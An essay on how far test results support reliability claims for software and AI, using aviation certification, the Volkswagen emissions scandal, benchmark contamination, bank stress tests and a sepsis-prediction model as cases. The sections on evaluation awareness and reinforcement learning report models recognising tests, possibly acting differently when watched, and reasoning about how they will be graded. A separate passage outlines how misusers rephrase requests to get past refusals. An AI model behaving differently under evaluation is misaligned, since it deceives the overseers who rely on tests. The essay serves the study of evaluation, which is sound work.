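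Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much a period without failures should raise our confidence in a program. If we start with no idea of its failure rate and see no failure in t hours, the chance of another s hours without one is about t/(t + s). The program therefore has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. After a thousand hours without a failure, its chance of running for another billion without one is about one in a million. Anyone who claims more needs good reasons, apart from the tests, to think that the program is reliable.

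In aviation, those reasons come from how engineers design and check an aircraft. According to Paul Alp's paper for Microsoft on aviation, a maker may show compliance through analysis, inspection or a system's architecture, as well as through testing.

For software, the main standard is DO-178C, which requires more work the more harm a failure could do. At level A, which covers software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and all the code back to a requirement. Their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if the code deploys the brakes when the wheels are down and turning, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the brakes deploy. Lower levels require less, and level E, which covers software whose failure would not affect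 safety, requires none of this.

DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any level. The belief that level A software is good enough for a one-in-a-billion target rests on engineering judgement and an impressive safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check its software against its specification. They attribute the accidents that did happen to faulty requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

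Airliners must be designed so that no single fault can bring one down, and this redundancy makes the target easier to reach. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. The maker can test each channel to the standard of one failure in 100,000 hours by running it for 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred test rigs could complete in about four months.

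The calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Two copies of the same program will make the same mistake on the same input, and separately written programs can share mistakes too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program written by different programmers, and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that proving independence at the required level would itself take an impossible amount of testing. A backup is still worth having, but developers can't simply multiply the two failure rates to calculate how often both systems will fail.

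### Applying aviation's methods to trained networks

Much of this work depends on engineers understanding what each part of a program is for. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and engineers can't trace a requirement to any particular one. They also can't write a complete requirement for a task such as recognising a pedestrian, which is why they train a network on examples.

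Aviation's measures of test coverage also lose most of their value when applied to neural networks. The program that runs a network consists mainly of multiplications and additions, done in much the same way for every input. Testing the network on a single photograph can run nearly all of the code, so full coverage is almost no evidence of how the network will treat another.

Researchers can sometimes replace testing with mathematical proof when a neural network is very small. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes how Guy Katz and colleagues verified safety properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. These networks had about 300 neurons, the simple units that make up a network. The method becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, and it requires access to the network's internal numbers, which companies often keep secret.

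Bloomfield and Rushby suggest surrounding a network with a *guard*, a simple and thoroughly checked program that blocks unsafe outputs. A guard can work without a detailed model of the system it protects. In a nuclear power station, for example, a few measurements of pressure, temperature and flow are enough to detect danger.

This approach works when checking an action is much easier than choosing it. A guard can easily check that an aircraft stays above a minimum speed, but no comparably simple rule can determine whether a chatbot's answer about chemistry would help somebody make a weapon. The programs that screen requests to language models are often trained networks themselves, so developers have to show that those are reliable. The developer of a general-purpose model also cannot list all the hazards, because it doesn't know what products other companies will build on the model.

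Aviation, the field with the strictest safety target, has begun to write rules for machine learning, but so far only for uses in which a person can still step in. In 2019 the standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States began joint work on a process for certifying products that contain machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in March 2024 for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later. The guidance is written for networks that stop learning before approval. It replaces some of the tracing of requirements to code with evidence about the training data and the network's operating conditions. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning this work into formal specifications.

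### When somebody is trying to make the system fail

The rule of three holds only if the trials are a fair sample of real use, the failures are independent, and nobody is searching for failures. Strigini made part of this point when he defended Kalra and Paddock's argument in an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He wrote that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's record does not fully meet this condition because it combines many versions of the company's software. Deliberate misuse of AI violates all of these conditions.

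People who misuse a model may write in another language, invent an innocent purpose, or divide a dangerous task into harmless-looking steps, so their requests are not drawn at random from the developer's test set. Levy and Perl cite a finding by Gabriel Stanovsky and colleagues that even minor changes in formatting caused leading language models to switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A model could therefore refuse 10,000 test requests and still comply when somebody presents the same requests differently.

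Failures also tend to come in groups. Suppose a tester produces 10,000 requests by making 100 small variations on each of 100 basic ideas. If the variations on an idea nearly always succeed or fail together, the tester has effectively run about 100 trials, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.03%. Failures also come in groups after release, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. When one person publishes a request that gets past the safeguards, thousands of others can use it the same day, so a system may go for months without a serious failure and then have thousands in a week.

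The original formula shows the effect of searching. Suppose that 10,000 clean trials have convinced a developer that at most 3 requests in 10,000 get through. If the true rate is that high, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is the same calculation in reverse, since the developer ruled out higher rates only because they would almost certainly have produced a failure in 10,000 trials. To keep the attacker's chance below 1%, the developer would need to reduce the failure rate to about one in a million, which takes 3 million clean trials to demonstrate.

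That is still too optimistic, because it assumes the attacker guesses blindly. A real attacker learns from each refusal and concentrates on whatever nearly worked. Attackers may also run automated searches or copy a method someone else has found. The developer's 3 million trials provide little evidence of how often such an attacker would succeed, however low the failure rate on random requests.

Other industries that face deliberate attack define the attacker first. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the *design basis threat*, a specified type of attacker that a nuclear plant or other critical facility must withstand. An AI developer could similarly claim that its safeguards will hold against, for example, a skilled person with a month to spend and no inside information. Each trial is then a full attempt by such a person, which is expensive. If one attempt fails, the chance that the next will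 succeed could still be as high as 95% under the exact formula. After ten failed attempts, the upper limit is still about 26%.

The rule of three remains useful for ordinary mistakes, such as a medical chatbot misreading a dose, as long as the test cases resemble the questions patients ask.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify AI systems against a numerical failure rate. They argue that major AI laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require developers to control risk but do not state how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

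In their procedure, a public authority first chooses the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which that limit must hold. For a car's automatic braking system, those conditions might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The developer then tests whether the system meets the limit, using the statistical tools RoMA and gRoMA, which do not require access to the network's internal workings.

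RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical adjustment, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to cause a failure. gRoMA repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

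The method is attractive because the curve lets the tool estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample. Its weakness is that the estimate for a one-in-a-billion failure depends on the curve's shape about six standard deviations from its centre. A few thousand altered photographs can show that the middle of the curve has roughly the right shape, but almost none of them fall that far out. If the real curve has a slightly thicker tail, the network could fail thousands of times more often than estimated.

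Checking RoMA against exact answers does not resolve this. For the small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA came within 1% of the true probabilities in under 16 minutes, while exact methods took hours. In a test with typing errors in a language model's input, it was off by 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the error is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

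Levy and Perl nevertheless use one failure in a billion hours as the target for their example of a braking system. They report no test results for it and leave a full trial on a real system to future work. They say a developer can calculate the required sample in advance with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, but they don't give the result. For a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence, it is about 2.3 quintillion photographs, which would take a computer 73 years to process at a billion photographs a second. Other formulas require far fewer, but even the zero-failure calculation requires 4.6 billion trials without a failure at that confidence. The developer would also have to convert a failure rate per photograph into one per hour of driving.

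The certificate would cover only the conditions the authority had chosen, and it would not cover malicious attacks. Levy and Perl acknowledge that scores from language models often do not follow a bell curve, in which case the formal guarantee does not hold. The method is therefore least suitable for the general-purpose models whose misuse most worries governments.

Testing is more promising for narrow systems with modest targets. Suppose a factory wanted a camera to miss fewer than one in 1,000 defective parts. It could demonstrate this at 99% confidence, without assuming a bell curve, if the camera caught every defect in a test of about 4,600 varied defective parts.

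The first stage of the proposal would be useful even without RoMA. An authority that had to publish an acceptable failure rate would have to defend it to the people who bear the risk. Before writing the rule, the authority could also calculate how many trials that rate would require. If no developer could run that many, the authority would know that it had to demand other evidence or restrict the system's use.

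## What if a product behaves differently when it is tested?

The calculations about clean trials assume that a product behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, in model years 2009 to 2016, that behaved differently when they were tested. The case led regulators in America and Europe to change how they test cars. AI testers now face several versions of the same problem.

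### The Volkswagen emissions case

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Before a company may sell a new car in the United States, it must show the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car stays under a limit for NOx. In the official laboratory test, the car runs through a published sequence of speeds on a set of rollers called a dynamometer. The fixed sequence makes results comparable between cars, but carmakers also know in advance exactly what the test will involve.

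Volkswagen admitted designing software to cheat US emissions tests in a statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department. In 2006, supervisors in engine development realised that they could not design a diesel that met the new, stricter US emissions limit and still attracted enough buyers. Engineers working for them wrote software that compared the car's movements with the published test sequences. When the two matched, the car ran in "dyno" mode, with its emission controls working well enough to pass. Otherwise it ran in "street" mode, with much weaker controls. In the larger engines, which Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi developed, the software made the car use less of the fluid that removes NOx from the exhaust, so Audi could fit a smaller fluid tank and leave more room in the boot.

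Some engineers objected in the autumn of 2006. A supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught. Six years later, parts began to fail in cars on the road, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode for too long. Volkswagen kept the software and made it better at recognising a test by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which does not happen on a dynamometer. It told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

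The EPA's routine checks missed the deception because the agency tested only a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory, where the cars' emissions were low. A small study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, led to its discovery. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, city streets and hill roads in California. They also tested two of the cars on a dynamometer.

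In the laboratory, those two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, about half and a third of the limit. On the road, the first exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the second by a factor of 5 to 20. The road tests started with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions compared with the laboratory tests. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on the hill route, where it emitted about ten times as much. Its results showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in most ordinary driving.

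Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers, and warned that three cars could not support general conclusions. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that both high-emitting cars were Volkswagens. The measurements could show a gap but not its cause. California's regulator spent more than a year asking Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and running its own tests, while the company offered false explanations and useless repairs. The EPA formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, criminal penalties came to $2.8 billion and civil penalties to $1.5 billion. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) later told a conference that the road study had a budget of about $69,000.

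### Testing on the road

European officials had known for years that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. According to a European Parliament text published by the Greens/EFA group, researchers working for the European Commission had measured average NOx emissions at two to four times the limits. In another analysis, from October 2014, the newest diesels emitted about seven times their limit. The Commission did not question how member states were enforcing the rules.

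One reason for the slow response may be that a gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove cheating. The old European laboratory test involved gentle driving, and a company could tune an engine to be clean at those speeds without using software to detect the test. The car would still pollute more on the road, but the company could say that it had met the standard as written.

The scandal made the European Union speed up reforms it had already begun, according to a 2019 paper by the European Court of Auditors. A new procedure called Real Driving Emissions measures NOx on public roads. Powertrain International's *Dieselgate. The European Court of Auditors gave its opinion* adds that member states must now test cars already in circulation, and that independent parties may run tests too. Traffic, weather and hills vary between road tests, so a car can't match its behaviour to a fixed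 sequence. But the portable equipment used on the road is less accurate, which is partly why European law at first allowed a new car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit there. The auditors also warned that manufacturers might find ways around the new tests, and that high costs could limit independent testing, EUbusiness reported.

The American response relied more on secrecy. The EPA added road tests and declined to tell carmakers what they involved. "They don't need to know," an EPA director said, according to DW's *Tighter US emissions tests after VW affair* (2015).

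An AI model's test results can differ from its performance in use for at least three reasons. The model may have seen the test questions during training, the company may have submitted a version tuned for the test, or the model may recognise that somebody is testing it.

### Test questions that a model has already seen

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. This is called *contamination*, and it can happen unintentionally, much as a student might find the exam paper in a pile of revision notes.

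SWE-bench Verified, for several years a standard test of programming ability, was especially exposed. In each of its 500 tasks, a model gets a real bug report from one of 12 public software projects and has to repair the code. Hidden tests then check the repair. The bug reports and the original programmers' repairs are all on the internet.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for contamination. The company had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each task to try to draw out details they should not have been able to supply. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's label, Google's model recited details of the repair, including line numbers.

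OpenAI also had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Often the hidden tests required a detail missing from the bug report, such as the name of a new function, so working repairs failed. Contamination helps more on these faulty tasks, because a model that has memorized the original repair can supply the missing detail. One OpenAI model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a setting that appeared in the software's later release notes but not in the task.

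The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Further gains might therefore have come mostly from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

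OpenAI's evidence shows that contamination occurred, but not how many points it added to any model's score. The questioning model also knew the answers, so it could have revealed some of them, though OpenAI checked the clearest cases for this. A developer could estimate the inflation by writing new tasks of the same kind and difficulty and measuring how much lower the model scores on them.

### Entries tuned for a leaderboard

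Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed set of questions. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players from their games. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests. Nobody can memorise the questions in advance, but a company can still learn what kinds of answers visitors like.

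When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, it advertised a score of 1417 on Arena for what it described as an experimental chat version (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April 2025 Arena stated that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). The version that the public could download did much worse when Arena added it, ranking 32nd according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

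Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised entries. Yann LeCun, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Customers suffer much like buyers of a car tuned to the laboratory test cycle, because they don't get the product that earned the score.

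Companies can also raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, which may be partly luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before the release of Llama 4, and that companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. To see how much luck could matter, the researchers secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

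Arena objected that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can discard its unlucky results benefits from noise. If it enters 27 identical models and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best score will on average be about 20 points above the model's true level. The advantage shrinks as votes accumulate. Arena calculated a gain of only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and none in the long run, because visitors keep voting after the model's release. It also said that it had published its policy on private testing in 2024 and that any developer could test models privately.

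Luck therefore can't explain a fall to 32nd place, but tuning might. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the same gain might not appear with human voters. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models.

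Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private entries. Arena planned a milder remedy. When a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label the winner's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. New votes correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because the model was tuned to voters' tastes, since the new voters have the same tastes. Only checking that the released model was the one tested would have caught Meta's substitution.

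### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also detect signs that it is being tested, such as an unusually tidy problem or an implausible story. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and how often they find it depends on how they measure it.

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, so testers can count how often it mentions a possible test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned one in up to a third of its runs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. These counts can be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

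*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A model's result was the probability that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with 0.5 equal to guessing and 1 to perfect recognition. Results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

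This method comes closer to measuring the upper limit of a model's ability to recognise tests, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. It still assumes that the model answers honestly. The results also depend on the conversations and questions used, not just on the model. Every model tended to judge conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than those written by other models, and a poor choice of questions could lower a result by 0.08. A 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues used different records and questions and found values of up to 0.83, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 is not good evidence of a trend.

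Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can check whether it distinguishes tests from real use without asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured six freely downloadable models this way and reports that all six make the distinction internally. Outsiders can't measure the leading commercial models this way, because the companies keep the internal numbers private.

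Some test results can still be useful when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Recognizing a chemistry exam, for example, doesn't give a model the knowledge needed to pass it. Recognition matters more in tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it will deceive a user when that would help it finish a task.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it identifies a conversation as a test. Suppose it correctly identifies 80% of tests and misidentifies 20% of real conversations as tests, which is roughly what a value of 0.88 implies. Its failures can then appear in only 20% of tests but in 80% of real conversations, so the failure rate in use is four times the rate in tests. Ten thousand tests without a failure would normally show that the failure rate in use is at most 3 in 10,000, but here they show only that it is at most 12 in 10,000.

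| Tests the model recognises | Real conversations it mistakes for tests | Highest failure rate in use after 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 in 10,000 |
| 80% | 20% | 12 in 10,000 |
| 95% | 5% | 57 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 297 in 10,000 |

If a product almost always recognizes when it is being tested, a record of 10,000 clean trials provides little more evidence than 100 clean trials of a product that can't recognize tests. Running more trials of the same kind is a poor solution, because the developer would need 99 times as many to make up for the lost evidence.

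Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise tests, and how often models act on that recognition is still an open problem. Several groups, including Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem in 2025, have found evidence that recognition can affect behaviour. When they altered the internal signals linked to it, models behaved differently in ways that matter for safety. A model that recognises a test might appear less safe than it is, because it behaves worse after concluding that nobody can get hurt, or safer than it is, because it does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

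Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish, beside each safety result, a measure of how easily models recognise the test. Readers could then see when a good result depends on the model behaving the same way outside the test. Developers can also make tests more like real use. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. This is the nearest AI equivalent to driving the car on a road, but Li and colleagues found that the original model's style affected the results even after they had replaced the last nine messages.

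### Cheating without a cheat

Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, with their supervisors' knowledge, but a model can learn to treat tests differently even if nobody at the company wants it to. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a developer rewards a model for doing well on many exercises. Many of these look like tests, and a model may earn more reward if it considers how its answers will be marked. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported in 2026 that this kind of reasoning appeared in OpenAI's o3 during training meant only to improve its abilities.

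Prosecutors reconstructed Volkswagen's scheme from emails and meetings, and the engineers could explain what each part of the software was for. If an AI model behaves differently when it is tested, investigators may find no such email and no line of code that detects the test. The developer could sincerely give an innocent explanation, and the public would still be left with a misleading result.

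American car law defines a *defeat device* as any element of design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and makes the emission controls less effective in normal driving, whatever the maker intended. There are exceptions, for example if the official test substantially includes those conditions or the change protects the engine from damage. A regulator could write a similar rule for AI that required developers to justify any drop in how well safeguards work outside the test. The rule would have to cover behaviour that a model learned in training, which nobody designed in the ordinary sense.

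### Secret models in bank stress tests

The EPA decided to hide its road tests from carmakers so that they couldn't prepare for them. American bank regulators have used the same approach for much longer, and their experience shows its drawbacks.

An example shows how a stress test leads to a capital requirement. Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of assets, weighted by risk, and $120 billion of capital, or 12%. In the imagined recession, the Federal Reserve's models predict losses of $60 billion and ordinary income of $30 billion. Ignoring tax, the bank's capital falls by $30 billion, to 9%.

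The Federal Reserve uses the fall of 3 percentage points to set a requirement called the *stress capital buffer*. It adds a year's planned dividends, say $5 billion or half a point, for a buffer of 3.5%. (The buffer can't be lower than 2.5%.) The bank must also meet the ordinary minimum of 4.5%, so it needs capital of 8%, or $80 billion, to pay dividends freely. The largest banks need more. If the models had predicted another $10 billion of losses, the bank would have needed another $10 billion of capital, so bankers care a great deal about what is in the models.

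The Federal Reserve published its scenarios each year and described its models in general terms, but it kept the full details private. If the models predicted losses of 8% on shop loans and 5% on equally risky hotel loans, a bank that knew this could replace $100 billion of shop loans with hotel loans. Its predicted losses and capital requirement would each fall by $3 billion, but it would be no safer. If every bank did the same, a bad year for hotels could threaten them all at once. Ben Bernanke, then the chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the regulator's models, including any mistakes in them.

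The scenarios needed less protection because the Federal Reserve normally published them in February and applied them to the assets a bank had held at the end of December. By the time a bank read them, it was too late to rearrange its loans for that year's test.

One argument for publishing the models is partly about fairness. A bank may have to hold billions of dollars more capital because of the models' results, and if it thinks the estimate is wrong, it can't find the error without seeing the calculation. Requirements also rose and fell from year to year in ways that banks found hard to predict. In December 2024, banking and business groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it had to let the public comment on the models and scenarios. Outside economists could also check published models, and might find them too lenient or too harsh.

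In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress-test models in full and to invite public comment on the models, later major changes to them, and each year's scenarios before using them. Michael Barr, a governor who had previously led the Fed's bank supervision, opposed the change because he thought it would weaken the test. Public comment also takes time, as the freeze on capital requirements until 2027 shows, and the risks to banks can change faster than a rule can.

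An earlier stress test illustrates that danger. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a federal office called OFHEO used a test it had published in detail to check Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. Both companies were still passing in 2008, shortly before the government had to rescue them. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that OFHEO had not updated its model as new mortgage data came in, and that its scenario did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Many banks' own tests before the crisis had the same weakness. Prices across the country went on to fall by more than a quarter. Whether a test is secret or published, it cannot show how a company would cope with a disaster that its scenario leaves out.

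### Private test sets for AI

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep test questions private. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, which cost more but are much less likely to end up in training data. Private questions also make it harder for a company to tune a model to particular questions.

Private benchmarks have the same drawback as the Federal Reserve's models, which is that outsiders can't check them. Three experts reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, and many faulty tasks still got through. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. OpenAI could find these faults because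 it could read the questions, the hidden tests and the original repairs. A private benchmark probably contains faults too, and if a developer writes, runs and marks it alone, the public has to take the score on trust. Classified benchmarks, which the American government has begun to use, are even harder for outside scientists to check.

Keeping test questions secret also does little to prevent evaluation awareness. A model may still detect that a question it has never seen looks like a test question, just as Volkswagen's software could have detected a secret laboratory test because the steering wheel didn't move.

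Testers can publish the definition of what they measure, the scoring rule and some sample questions, and let a few outside experts inspect the rest in confidence. They can also publish old questions once they replace them, so that anyone can look for faults in past results. As with the bank scenarios, they can require a developer to hand over the finished model before anyone reveals the questions. This works for only one round, because the questions may then enter the next model's training data.

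The EPA can keep its emissions test route secret because the limit on NOx is public, and any laboratory with portable equipment can choose its own route and measure the same gas. This advantage would be harder to reproduce in AI testing. Independent laboratories could write their own private questions about a published property such as bias, but existing bias benchmarks often rank models differently, so two laboratories could follow this plan carefully and still disagree about which model is biased.

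## Do test results still hold in use, and after the system is updated?

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three people who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals want software to warn them sooner. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the program from more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. When researchers elsewhere tested it on their own patients, the results were often much worse than Epic's.

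### The Epic sepsis model

Epic measured the program's accuracy by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is again no better than guessing. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the program on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays. The program's AUC was only 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6 on the program's scale, it missed 67% of the sepsis cases, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The program was most useful when it flagged a patient whom doctors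 had not treated in time, which it did for just 183 patients.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and had dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program had therefore learned to predict when doctors would notice sepsis. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

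A later study of 77,000 patients at the same university measured how much this mattered. The program's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers used every score from a patient's stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). An AUC of 0.53 is barely better than chance, and a warning is most valuable at this stage, before the doctor suspects anything.

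### Why results differ between hospitals

The program's accuracy also varied with the patients. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals. The program was less accurate at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

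Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms and can be retrained on a hospital's own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures. When the researchers excluded scores generated after doctors had begun to act, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

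The four health systems still got quite different results. To compare them, Wong and colleagues found the score cutoff needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
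| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Each of the four health systems had retrained the program before using it, so they were running different models under the same name.

MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because fewer of its patients had sepsis. Of every 1,000 MetroHealth patients in the analysis, about 18 had sepsis, and the program flagged 11 of them. It also flagged 4% of the other 982, or 39 people, so only about a fifth of the alerts were correct. In Oregon, 64 patients in every 1,000 had sepsis. With MetroHealth's detection and false-alarm rates, about half of the alerts there would have been correct.

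Hospital routines also affect how well the score works. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on it in a patient's first hour unless they have a blood count result, which some hospitals get faster than others. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the analysis. If we count those patients as missed, the threshold that caught 60% of the analyzed cases caught about 42% of all cases.

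The AUC also depends on which patients are included and how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three widely used definitions of sepsis. The hospitals had trained the program on the definition that gave 0.89. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, and giving such people low scores can raise a program's AUC. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 under the definition used in training.

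### Testing the system around a model

An AUC describes a model's scores. Whether patients benefit also depends on the rest of the system, including who sees an alert, how many false alarms they have already had that day, and what they do next. The study by Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients fared better, unlike the Swedish mammography trial, which compared two complete ways of reading scans.

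A developer can test a model once and give the result to every customer, but each customer has to test its own system. One fairly cheap way to start is a silent trial. For more than five months, Mass General Brigham's computers calculated and stored the sepsis scores without showing them to staff. The hospitals learned how accurate the scores were for their own patients before anyone could act on an inaccurate one. But a silent trial can't show how doctors will respond to alerts.

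Testing becomes harder once the alerts are live. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order them can make its own prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this problem, but found that recorded rates of sepsis had not changed after the new version arrived.

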